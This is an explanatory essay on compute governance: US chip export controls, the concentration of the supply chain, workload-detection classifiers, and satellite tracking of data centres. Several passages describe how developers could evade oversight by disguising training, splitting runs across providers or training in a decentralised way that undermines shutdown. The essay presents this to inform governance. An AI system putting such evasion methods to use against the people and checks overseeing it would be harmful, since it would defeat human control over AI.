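# Does general-purpose AI compute weaken physical control over AI?

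## Background: how AI chips are made, measured and regulated

Compute governance means overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) through computing hardware ("compute"). It borrows from how governments monitor nuclear material, weapons and some chemicals, which they do partly through equipment. They inspect plants, license shipments and put pressure on the few factories that can make the parts. A physical leverage point is a place, shipment or supplier through which an authority can see, deny or stop an activity.

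Several features of AI seem to make it hard to control physically. Developers train models and then run them (inference) on chips that can do a great deal of other work. A customer can rent those chips from another country, and the finished model is a file that can be copied like any other. But the chips are physical objects and very hard to make. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) base their case for compute governance on this contrast. They argue that data, algorithms and trained models spread easily, while an authority can detect large clusters of chips, count chips and keep them from particular users, and a handful of firms dominate the supply chain. Researchers and officials disagree about whether physical control is now weakening, surviving or moving to other points. Most of the evidence comes from one case, the US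 controls on AI chips for China since October 2022.

### Seeing, denying and stopping

"Control" can mean the power to see what somebody is doing, to deny them equipment, or to stop an activity already under way. An authority can have one of these powers without the others. For example, a government could know where every chip in a foreign data centre is and still be unable to switch any of them off. Sastry and colleagues similarly distinguish visibility, allocation and enforcement, but their "allocation" is broader than denial because it includes giving chips to projects that a government wants to encourage.

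### From lithography machine to model

Making an H100, the data-centre chip that Nvidia announced in 2022, requires a lithography machine that prints circuit patterns onto a silicon wafer with extreme ultraviolet light. The Dutch company ASML makes these machines and knows who buys them. It can refuse a sale, and a government whose export rules cover the machines can block one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists ASML's machines among the equipment covered by US controls. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2024) explains that chipmaking equipment built abroad can fall under US rules merely because it contains a chip from a plant that depends on certain US technology. At this stage nobody can see who will train which AI models, and the same machine can also print phone chips.

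Nvidia designs the H100, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes it. TSMC is a foundry, a factory that produces chips to other firms' designs. The H100 is made with a process customised for Nvidia and has 80 billion transistors on a piece of silicon, the die, of 814 square millimetres (Nvidia, 2022). The foundry holds the full layout, so it knows more about the hardware than anyone except the designer, and US law makes use of this. Under *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip it wants to ship is a controlled data-centre chip. It can overcome the presumption if a designer with approved or authorised status vouches for the chip's performance. It can also do so if the foundry or an approved packaging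 company attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors, well under half the number in an H100. BIS narrowed these routes for some designers in November 2026. A foundry that cannot overcome the presumption must follow the licensing rules for controlled chips.

The logic die does the arithmetic and needs memory close by to supply its data. According to the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, an H100 combines one logic die with five stacks of high-bandwidth memory. A packaging company, or the foundry itself, joins them. Memory makers and packagers can therefore also refuse a customer. BIS gave them a legal reason to do so in December 2024, when it added the memory stacks to the control list as a separate item, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*. The entry covers memory with a bandwidth of more than two gigabytes per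 second per square millimetre. It excludes memory already packaged with a processor, because separate limits apply to the finished chip.

Server makers then mount the chips, typically four or eight to a machine. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes a separate list entry for computers and assemblies that contain controlled chips, so the chips remain controlled after they are built into a server. The server maker or its distributor knows the immediate buyer and can refuse the order. If the goods leave the United States, the exporter must also keep records and clear them through customs, which gives officials a chance to look at the declared shipment. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security also required that an independent laboratory examine every shipment of some chips bound for China before export.

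Up to this point, refusing has meant withholding hardware. That power is mostly gone once the server is running in a data centre, but the operator can still switch the machines off, and a government with authority over the site can order it to. Outsiders can also notice the data centre by its power use. Nvidia rates the server version of the H100 at up to 700 watts, so ten thousand of them can draw seven megawatts before cooling and networking. But Ansari points out that power use alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling, and that no published study has measured how often such detection would raise a false alarm.

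If the operator is a cloud provider, its customers have remote access, meaning that they use the chips over a network and never take delivery of them. Unlike the electricity company, the provider knows which chips a customer uses, for how long and with how much internet traffic. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues note in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that this allows some inferences, because a cluster that serves a model to users needs constant traffic, while a training cluster usually reads data stored on site. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs in cooperative settings. Nobody has systematically tested them on customers who disguise their work, and accuracy falls when a customer splits training between providers. The H100 also has a "confidential computing" mode that protects data and software while in use, so a provider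 may know how much a customer computes but not what. The provider can still close the account, which is among the most direct ways to stop an activity anywhere in the chain. A company that trains on its own chips in its own building has no provider that can cut it off.

Training produces a file of model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware, and ASML, TSMC and the server maker cannot recall the file. The United States added certain weights to its control list in January 2025. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, and it deleted the entry in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

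Firms along this chain face a trade-off between how widely they can restrict hardware and how much they know about its use. Those at the start can withhold hardware from a whole country but know almost nothing about how it will eventually be used. The cloud provider near the end knows a fair amount about use, but only for its own customers.

### What "general-purpose" means

General-purpose compute is hardware that can run many kinds of work, so its presence does not show what it is used for. People who argue about it tend to conflate three properties, each of which makes a different kind of control harder.

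Generality of use means that one chip can run any workload. Nvidia promoted the H100 for language models, climate modelling, genome analysis and route planning for warehouse robots, so an inspector who finds a room of H100s cannot conclude that they are being used to train AI. But graphics processing units (GPUs) have become more specialised for AI. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) traces how they began as hardware for games, became tools for scientific computing, and from 2017 gained special cores for the matrix arithmetic at the centre of AI. In the server version of the H100, only two of the 66 processor clusters can still render graphics. A hall of H100s is therefore better evidence of AI work than a hall of ordinary processors, though it cannot show which model is running or whether anyone is training it.

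Generality of place means that a workload can run at any site with enough suitable chips, power and networking. Unlike uranium mining, which has to happen where the ore is, a training run can move to where electricity is cheap or regulators are lenient. This weakens controls tied to territory. The choice of site is still somewhat constrained, because large jobs need chips that exchange data quickly, which favours placing machines close together. Each H100 has 900 gigabytes per second of direct bandwidth to neighbouring chips, compared with 128 over a standard connection inside a computer.

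Generality of holder means that an owner can resell chips or rent them out, and they work just as well for the next user. Units of the same model are fungible, so any one can replace any other, regardless of location or owner. A single H100 can also be split into seven isolated parts for different users. Resale and rental are a problem for licensing, because approval of a buyer covers only the first holder.

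A chip that can run almost any program can still come from a specialised factory that almost nobody else could build. The H100 is made with a process customised for one company, and Del Sozzo and colleagues observe that large GPU dies often approach the maximum size that the patterning equipment can produce. Much of the disagreement about physical control is over whether the chip's general use after sale matters more than its specialised manufacture.

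### How to measure a chip and a training run

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and the total number used to train a model measures the size of the training run. FLOPS measures speed in operations per second. An H100 chip can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second at its peak. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers when training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. A single H100 running at peak speed would take about 320 years to reach that threshold, while ten thousand would take about twelve days. Real runs take longer because chips do not run at peak speed throughout.

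US export rules use another measure, total processing performance (TPP), which describes the chip and not the job. The official formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of times per second, in trillions, that the chip can multiply two numbers and add a third. Manufacturers count each multiply-and-add as two operations, which is why the formula has a 2, and their published speeds normally include this doubling. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. In practice, TPP is the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second times the number of bits.

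There is one trap. Nvidia's specification for the server version of the H100 lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations a second, but this figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros in the data. BIS counts only calculations without the shortcut, which halves the number to 1,979. Multiplied by 8 bits, that makes a TPP of 15,832, or about 15,800. The same arithmetic works for other number sizes and for the A100, Nvidia's previous data-centre chip:

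| Chip and number size | Trillion operations per second, without sparsity | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 8-bit | 1,979 | 15,832 |
| H100, 16-bit | 989.5 | 15,832 |
| H100, 64-bit | 67 | 4,288 |
| A100, 8-bit | 624 | 4,992 |
| A100, 16-bit | 312 | 4,992 |

The main control limit is a TPP of 4,800. The A100 is just above it, and the H100 is at 3.3 times the limit. The H100 would fall below the limit if measured at 64 bits, the precision that some scientific work needs, but BIS uses a chip's highest score at any precision. A second test covers chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more if they also have a performance density (TPP divided by die area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. The H100's density is about 19.4. The Institute for Progress puts the H100 at almost ten times the threshold, which matches the 1,600 threshold, not the 4,800 one.

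Analysts add up the computing power of different chips by converting it into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of one H100. Measured by TPP, an A100 counts as a little under a third of an H100-equivalent. The 12,000,000 TPP figure in BIS's November 2026 rule on remote access equals roughly 760. Converting by TPP is somewhat crude because it doesn't account for memory. An H200 has the same logic die as an H100 and so counts as one H100-equivalent, but its larger, faster memory makes it better at inference.

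### The basics of US export control

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular transaction. The Bureau of Industry and Security tells exporters to begin by asking what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

The control list classifies AI chips under entry 3A090, which contains the limits of 4,800 and 1,600 along with a lower band for less powerful chips. The entry applies to GPUs, Google-style tensor processors and custom chips alike. It excludes chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres. This exemption makes a small allowance for general-purpose use. Performance figures alone do not distinguish a gaming card from an AI card, so BIS also looks at how the company sells it.

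The foreign direct product rules bring an H100 made in Taiwan and sold in Malaysia under American jurisdiction. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, the United States claims authority over certain goods made abroad if they are the direct product of listed US technology or software, or if they come from a plant where essential equipment, including testing equipment, is itself such a product. Since advanced foundries use American tools and design software, the claim covers most of the world's AI chips. Not every sale needs a licence, because the rules determine only whether US law applies. The exporter then has to work out whether a licence is required.

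Those questions separate destination, end user and end use. If a seller ships a server to Shenzhen, the destination triggers the licence requirement. If the seller ships it to a Chinese company's office in Germany, the end user triggers the requirement. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that firms with headquarters in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, need a licence wherever they operate. If a German company buys the server for its own data centre in Germany and rents out computing power to customers in China, only the end use can bring the sale under control. Since November 2026, it has done so for rentals above a set size.

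A licence application must include a purchase order and the total TPP of the goods, and BIS generally limits the approved quantity to the order, according to the copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile. The policy officials use to review applications can change while the list stays the same. Until January 2026, they presumed they would refuse licences to export chips such as the H200 to China. Since then, they have decided case by case when the exporter meets certain conditions, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. An increase in H200s in China after that date would therefore reflect the change in US policy at least as much as any failure of physical control.

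Export controls mainly test whether a government can deny others hardware. The number of chips that reached China without a licence measures how well the United States withheld hardware, but it gives little information about whether a government could see or stop a training run on its own territory. Ansari adds that the controls depend on being able to check end use after the sale, detect diversion (the movement of controlled chips to an unlicensed buyer or country), and keep restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power in the cloud. The controls do not themselves provide these abilities.

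## The case that general-purpose compute weakens physical control

People who think physical control is weakening usually compare AI with older inspection systems, above all the nuclear one. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. At a specialised plant, an inspector can work out from the equipment and materials what the operator is doing.
2. A hall of general-purpose chips does not allow that inference, because the same machines can train a model, serve one to users or simulate the weather.
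3. Networks separate the user from the machine. The person who decides what the chips compute may be in another country and may be using several sites at once.
4. The product is a file. If somebody has already copied it elsewhere, closing the site does not bring it back.
5. Rules tied to places and shipments therefore let an authority see less of AI, and stop less of it, than similar rules do for nuclear weapons.

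Some of these steps hold for any model, but others hold only for models much smaller than the largest, or only for a developer willing to accept a slow and wasteful training run.

### What inspectors can learn from uranium

Operators enrich uranium by passing it as a gas through linked centrifuges, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that an operator can rearrange centrifuges that make reactor fuel to make weapon-usable uranium. An inspector who only counted centrifuges would learn how much uranium the plant could enrich, but not to what level or for what purpose.

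Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) get most of the missing evidence from the uranium, which is rare and radioactive. States under inspection must declare how much they hold and where. Inspectors weigh containers, send samples to laboratories, and put stored material under seals and cameras. They also check that the building matches its declared design. According to the IAEA's *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019), a state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement must submit preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build.

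These checks worked together at Fordow, an Iranian enrichment plant. In November 2022, Iran declared that it would link two cascades of 166 centrifuges each to enrich gas from 5% to 60%. On 21 January 2023, inspectors arrived unannounced and found the cascades connected in a substantially different way. Iran then told the IAEA that it had made the change on 16 January, later on the same day as another unannounced inspection. On 22 January, inspectors took samples where the product is drawn off, and the laboratory found particles enriched to as much as 83.7%, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023). Iran blamed unintended fluctuations, and later samples from the product cylinder were enriched to up to 60%, as declared. The particles did not prove that Iran had meant to enrich beyond 60%, but inspectors had found the new connections within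 five days.

Nuclear inspection does not always go this well. Baker reports that an earlier system, built around declared sites, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. In June 2022, the IAEA removed 27 cameras and other equipment at Iran's request, and it later said it could no longer re-establish a continuous record of how many centrifuges Iran had made. So the first step of the argument should be that inspectors can infer what a specialised plant is doing if they know where it is and can get in.

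### The same inspector in a hall of GPUs

An inspector in a hall of ten thousand H100s could count the chips, trace the network cables and check the electricity supply. The inspector could then calculate that the hall, running at peak speed, could pass the EU's training-compute threshold within two weeks, but would not know whether anyone had done such a training run.

The "feed material" is electricity and data, and the electricity is the same whatever the chips compute. The way the chips are connected gives a little evidence of their use. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) points out that customers who want many chips joined by a high-bandwidth network are much more likely than others to be planning large-scale training. But big weather simulations also need fast links, as does serving a model too large for one machine.

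The biggest difference is that switching uses leaves less physical evidence in a GPU hall than in an enrichment plant. Iran had to change physical connections, and the enriched uranium left particles that inspectors could collect. The operator of a GPU hall can switch from training to weather simulation by loading different software, and the chips keep no comparable trace of the earlier job. There may be logs, but inspectors would be relying on records the operator produced.

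An inspector could ask to see the code and data, but the operator's government has good reasons to refuse. Daley (2026) observes in *Proving the Negative* that one cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking a single declared training run could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and how a leading laboratory organises its work. Daley compares this with biotechnology, where a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents, and the surrounding facility may hold trade secrets unrelated to weapons. General-purpose compute therefore makes outside observation less informative, and also makes it harder for a state to accept the closer inspection that would supply the missing information.

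### Telling workloads apart from outside

Training differs physically from other work. It takes about three times as much computation per token (a small piece of text) as inference, because the chips also have to calculate how to adjust the weights. It is unclear whether an outsider can measure this difference.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed sorting workloads into training, inference and non-AI work as an open research question. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, the 95% accuracy that Ansari cites comes from classifiers trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing cluster. That figure does not show that the classifiers could tell a disguised training run from a weather simulation.

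Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, a paper for the AI conference AAAI, mostly sidestep the problem. Their method has a cloud provider compare each job with three limits:

- C, the total number of operations
- R, the number of operations per second
- B, the bandwidth between machines

The provider labels a job "training" if the customer declares it as training or if it reaches all three limits. A job that reaches one or two is "potentially training", and a job that reaches none is "non-training". For a law that applies above 10^26 operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting C at 10^24. They would set R low enough that training a frontier model below it would take at least three or four years. For a run of 10^26 operations, R would be roughly the peak speed of a thousand H100s.

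Seferis and Fist argue from assumptions about what providers can record. They did not run the method on real workloads, so they have no accuracy figure of their own. They also point out that the datasets behind earlier classifiers do not represent frontier training. Their rules would label a weather simulation "training" if it reached all three limits. They accept false alarms because only a few companies work at this scale and a regulator can follow up. The method finds customers who could be training a large model, and an inspector would then have to establish whether they are. Its one real strength is that a customer can add fake activity to a job but cannot remove the computation that training needs.

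Two groups have since measured how well classification works. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia GPUs already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Across nine GPU models, their classifier distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged about 3% of the non-training samples. They then tested it against twenty families of disguise. Detection stayed above 99% for training spread over several GPUs in one server, but fell as low as 43% when an evader who had studied the detector used an unfamiliar disguise.

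These results depend on honest readings. A cloud provider can collect such readings from a tenant who controls only the rented software, but an operator who controls the whole machine can send a regulator forged readings. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) likewise starts from the premise that current GPUs expose little telemetry that an outsider can trust, and that a resourceful operator can modify the GPUs.

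Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, identified workloads without relying on the operator's software. They clamped a current probe around the power supply cables of one H200 GPU and took five-second recordings while it ran seventeen language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. From the power signal alone, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI computation with 97% accuracy. They also tested four ways of disguising training, each on a classifier that had been given examples of only the other three. It detected at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. Under the fourth, which mixed light training with inference, it detected between 48% and 88%, or at least 98% after they added a rule aimed at that pattern. However, a regulator would need physical access to the chips and probably a continuous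 presence on site. The test also covered only one GPU and models of at most 21 billion parameters.

Satellite images, electricity use and a look at the racks don't show what a GPU is doing. Someone who can attach an instrument to the chips, or trust the readings from them, has a much better chance of telling, so the claim that nobody can is too strong. A cloud provider can do this with the chips its tenants use, but a foreign government would need the other side's permission.

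### Splitting a run to stay under a threshold

Many rules, including the EU's, set a threshold for the number of computing operations, so regulators don't have to determine what a chip is doing. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball published in Hyperdimensional in autumn 2024, gave several reasons to think that such thresholds would not last. As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold applies to ever smaller companies, so legislators have to raise it. But developers also get more out of each operation, so models below the new threshold catch up with older ones above it. Reasoning models also do more of their computing when they answer a question, which a threshold for training does not count. Ball thought OpenAI's first reasoning models would probably have escaped SB 1047, a vetoed California bill meant to cover the next generation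 of models.

Ball also objected that a developer could split a run among several data centres, making it less "legible to the state". He had in mind know-your-customer rules, which require a provider to identify its customers. If the rules apply only above a published number of operations, anyone who wants to avoid them knows how small to make each part of the run. Four providers could share a run of 10^26 FLOP equally, and each would see only 2.5 × 10^25. Ball was not very worried about the leading companies doing this, but he asked what would happen if another actor did.

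In 2024, he acknowledged that he did not know whether a training run could span data centres owned by different companies or different types of chips, and he thought training on millions of home computers was unlikely. He still expected progress because almost everyone in AI would benefit from it. He concluded more broadly that policymakers should assume by default that they do not control AI.

Seferis and Fist describe an easier way to split a training run than the one Ball worried about. A developer trains for a while with one provider, saves the half-trained weights, and continues with another. This needs no new training technique, because the model is a file that the developer can move at any stage. They call all such splitting "compute structuring", after the practice of breaking up bank transfers to avoid money-laundering reports.

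They would counter it by having the provider or regulator add up a customer's suspicious jobs when those jobs follow one another, or when they run in parallel and exchange a lot of data. With C at 10^24, a developer would have to cut a run of 10^26 operations into more than a hundred pieces to keep each one below that limit, so Ball's four-way split would fail. Each piece would also have to stay below the limits on speed and bandwidth.

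But the sums only work if providers share their records, which they only partly do. The method also starts from a customer's identity, so a developer with several convincing false identities could defeat the check on consecutive jobs. Seferis and Fist concede that the method would also fail against parallel pieces that exchange almost no data. Ball is therefore right about a threshold that each provider applies alone, but whether he is right about thresholds in general depends on providers sharing information, which governments could require but mostly have not.

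### Spread, detection and the off switch

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes distributed from decentralised training, which Ball's essay puts under one name. In distributed training, one operator coordinates several distant data centres. In decentralised training, many parties contribute hardware over the internet without a central coordinator. Both rely on methods that reduce how often the machines must exchange data, and the paper discusses three risks that follow.

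Compute structuring becomes easier when the pieces of a training run need to communicate less. The machines that trained INTELLECT-1 over the internet synchronised only once every 38 minutes. A provider could still look for regular bursts of traffic to the same addresses, but Kryś and colleagues expect that developers could hide this pattern. They find that work on customer checks and workload monitoring is moving too slowly to deal with the problem.

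Kryś and colleagues also expect capabilities to spread, because decentralised training would let people without a large data centre pool their hardware, possibly including consumer GPUs. They consider it especially suitable for post-training, the later stage in which developers improve an existing model. This would matter most if the companies that now publish their models' weights stopped doing so.

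The last risk is to what they call "shutdownability", the option of halting the training or use of a dangerous model. Publishing a model's weights does not remove that option entirely, because anyone who wants to run a large model for many users still needs specialised chips, usually in a data centre that an authority can find. A true peer-to-peer network might have no such place. If an authority raided one site, the other machines would reorganise, carry on and accept a replacement. However, no training system was fully decentralised in this sense in 2025, so this is a forecast about a design that its supporters were still working towards.

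### How far each step reaches

Anyone with access to a model's files can copy them, whatever the model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Early detection therefore matters more than it does with uranium. Daley writes that a system that detects a forbidden run only after somebody has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". However, anyone who copies a large model still needs many chips to serve more than a few users.

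Remote use is also possible at any scale, but it hides small jobs much better than large ones. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud providers can host a frontier training run, so a regulator would have only a few companies to ask. A small job can run almost anywhere. Stripping the safety training from an open-weight model, for example, can take so little compute that it falls below any threshold designed for frontier runs. Models trained outside the large data centres were also well behind the leaders, on the evidence Kryś and colleagues had in 2025. The decentralised models they describe had around 10 billion parameters and scored worse than others of similar size.

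The argument that developers can disguise training assumes they will accept a large loss of efficiency. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, disguise cut training speed by between 28% and 69%. If the same losses applied to a large cluster, a developer who needed ten thousand chips for an undisguised run would need about 14,000 to 33,000 to finish a disguised one in the same time. The developer would have to obtain and power the extra chips, which would make the hardware more conspicuous even if its use were hidden. The developer could instead train more slowly. But Seferis and Fist put a typical frontier run at about 100 days, and a developer who stretched it to three years or more to stay below their speed limit would finish with an outdated model. A government that wanted one particular capability and did not care about keeping up might still accept the extra chips or the delay.

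The conclusion that physical rules detect and prevent less is therefore strongest for small models and for runs on hardware that the developer owns. It has little bearing on refusals to ship chips to a country, because a government can keep those chips from being used for AI there without knowing what anyone would compute with them. Because the chips are general-purpose, a refusal also harms weather forecasters and drug researchers, which is partly why *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* calls compute governance "a blunt instrument".

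Kryś and colleagues take the same view of their own findings, arguing that training with less communication changes how developers can arrange their chips but does not reduce how many they need. The largest companies can also adopt any improvement that the decentralised projects invent. They therefore do not expect export controls to lose relevance in the foreseeable future. In the abstract for their workshop talk, they go slightly further and call the controls "relevant and effective".

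## The case that physical control survives

People who think physical control survives can accept that an outsider often cannot tell what a chip is computing. They rely on the fact that only a few companies can make the best chips, and that anyone who wants to train a leading model needs an enormous number of them. Sastry and colleagues turn this into four properties of computing power:

- Detectability: large-scale AI takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, so it is hard to hide.
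- Excludability: chips are physical objects, so their holder can keep other people from using them.
- Quantifiability: an authority can measure, report and verify computing power.
- Supply chain concentration: a few companies dominate several essential steps of production, and nobody can expand supply quickly.

Sastry and colleagues rate computing power "high" on all four criteria, and don't give data, algorithms or skilled people a "high" on any of them. These ratings are judgements, but they are specific enough to check. They rate a finished model "low" on detectability because a single copy can run on fairly little hardware. They therefore want governments to regulate the development of the most capable models as well as their use.

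### Does the chip's purpose matter?

General-purpose chips make it easier to hide what a cluster is used for, but they don't make the building easier to hide, because a cluster that draws a hundred megawatts needs the same cooling whether it trains a model or simulates the weather. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that an owner could conceal a cluster by building it underground or inside another industrial plant, though in 2024 they knew of no AI supercomputer hidden this way.

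Excludability doesn't depend on the chip's purpose either. While one customer is using a chip, nobody else can use the same capacity, and whoever holds the chip can unplug it. Ideas are harder to restrict. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict RSA, a method of encrypting messages. But a government can get a chip unplugged only if it has authority over the holder. Otherwise it has to stop the chip before it leaves the seller.

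Counting chips also works the same way whatever the chips are used for. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales describes how the research group does this without access to order books. It takes the revenue that Nvidia reports each quarter, splits it among chip models using what executives tell investors, and divides each part by an estimated price. For sales outside China up to October 2025, this gave 4.3 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 2.54 million of its successor, Blackwell. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has given round figures of 4 million and 3 million. The estimates are close enough to his figures to be useful for comparing companies or countries, but the Blackwell estimate is about 460,000 chips lower than his, and an error of that size could hide a large cluster.

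Comparing different chips is less neutral, because H100-equivalents leave out memory, which matters more for some uses than for others.

The supply chain is concentrated because advanced chips are hard to make, so ASML would have the same hold over advanced chipmaking even if every chip went into a phone. Three of the four properties therefore depend very little on what the chips are for. The fourth, detectability, depends on it only when someone wants to know what is happening inside a data center.

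### How few suppliers there are

ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Among foundries that make chips for other companies, TSMC had about 90% of the market for its more advanced processes in 2020 and Samsung had the rest, according to Sastry and colleagues. Outside China, high-bandwidth memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

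Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs in 2023. Its share of all AI computing power is lower because Google and Amazon design their own AI chips. But TSMC makes Google's chips as well as Nvidia's, taking Google's orders through the chip company Broadcom. More competition among chip designers has therefore not given them more foundries to choose from.

China is the best test of how hard it is to get around these suppliers, because it has the money and a strong reason to try. In *Will Huawei catch up to Nvidia by 2030?* (2026), Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The high end of the estimate's uncertainty range is 6%.

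Memory is the tightest limit. In its model, Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia will use 52% of the world's high-bandwidth memory in 2026, while China's largest memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to produce it in volume. Chinese firms stockpiled more than ten million foreign memory stacks before the December 2024 controls, and Epoch AI expects these to run out in 2026.

Huawei also depends on SMIC, China's leading foundry, which cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines and has to build up fine patterns in repeated passes with older equipment. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia is using for its next generation. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cites reports that fewer than half of SMIC's chips worked, compared with 90% of TSMC's on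 a similar process. Huawei seems to have responded by making its dies smaller, since a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. Its 2025 flagship had two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each, while the two in its 2026 flagship are about 400 each.

### Finding data centres from orbit

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database shows how much an outsider can learn without visiting a site. Researchers start with news reports, company announcements and local permits, then look for the building in satellite images. From above, an AI data centre can resemble a warehouse, but researchers can recognise it by the cooling equipment around it or on its roof, the rows of backup generators, and the electrical substation nearby.

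The cooling equipment is the most useful for measurement, because nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat. Researchers identify the type of cooling unit, count and measure its fans, and estimate how much heat it can remove from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. They then calculate:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

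IT power is the computing hardware's electrical capacity, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources such as lighting. At a Google building in Omaha, for example, images showed seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly what a permit document implied.

Most results are less precise. Epoch AI estimates that about 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site listed at 1,000 megawatts could easily have 750 or 1,350. Misidentifying the type of cooling can cause a much larger error. The researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft building in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of its size. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* says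 that Epoch AI's public description doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes the work harder for others to repeat.

The largest AI data centers are too big to overlook. In September 2026, the largest was Colossus 2, which SpaceX owns in Tennessee, with an estimated power capacity of 946 megawatts. By November, a site that Amazon and Anthropic share at New Carlisle had passed it with about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The gap is well within the margin of error, so the order could be wrong. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

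So far, developers have kept building larger data centers despite the difficulty of powering them. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. Microsoft's site in Wisconsin should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* reports that OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, needs a plot larger than 450 football pitches, a few thousand construction workers and about two years of building. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) attributes the growth in training mainly to larger supercomputers.

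The method also works in a country that has not agreed to inspection. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) applies it to a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, but one zone has far fewer cooling towers. The paper excludes that zone because modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, and so need more cooling. In this case, the specialisation of AI hardware helps an observer judge which buildings are likely to contain it.

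That left four buildings with an estimated 286 megawatts. Water vapour above a tower and coloured "ghosts" around moving fans suggested that three of the buildings were running. Cottier and Bye estimate their computing power at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about fourteen times as much. Horinger now has roughly as much computing power as the world's largest site had in August 2024, when Epoch AI's record began at 80,000 H100-equivalents.

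The four Horinger buildings would have about 30% of Colossus 2's power capacity, but the three that are running have 7% of its computing power. Most of this difference comes from the chips inside, which the images cannot show. Cottier and Bye inferred what chips the buildings hold from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming a four-month delay between sale and use. The same problem arises when comparing whole countries. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States, a little over twice as much. But the United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022. Everlyn and colleagues also note that published estimates of China's capacity had differed by a factor of fifteen.

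In early December 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered only 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%. Sites under 100 megawatts are easy to miss. Some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips and have no obvious fans outside. Permits are scarce in some countries, and even a well-measured building may have secret tenants.

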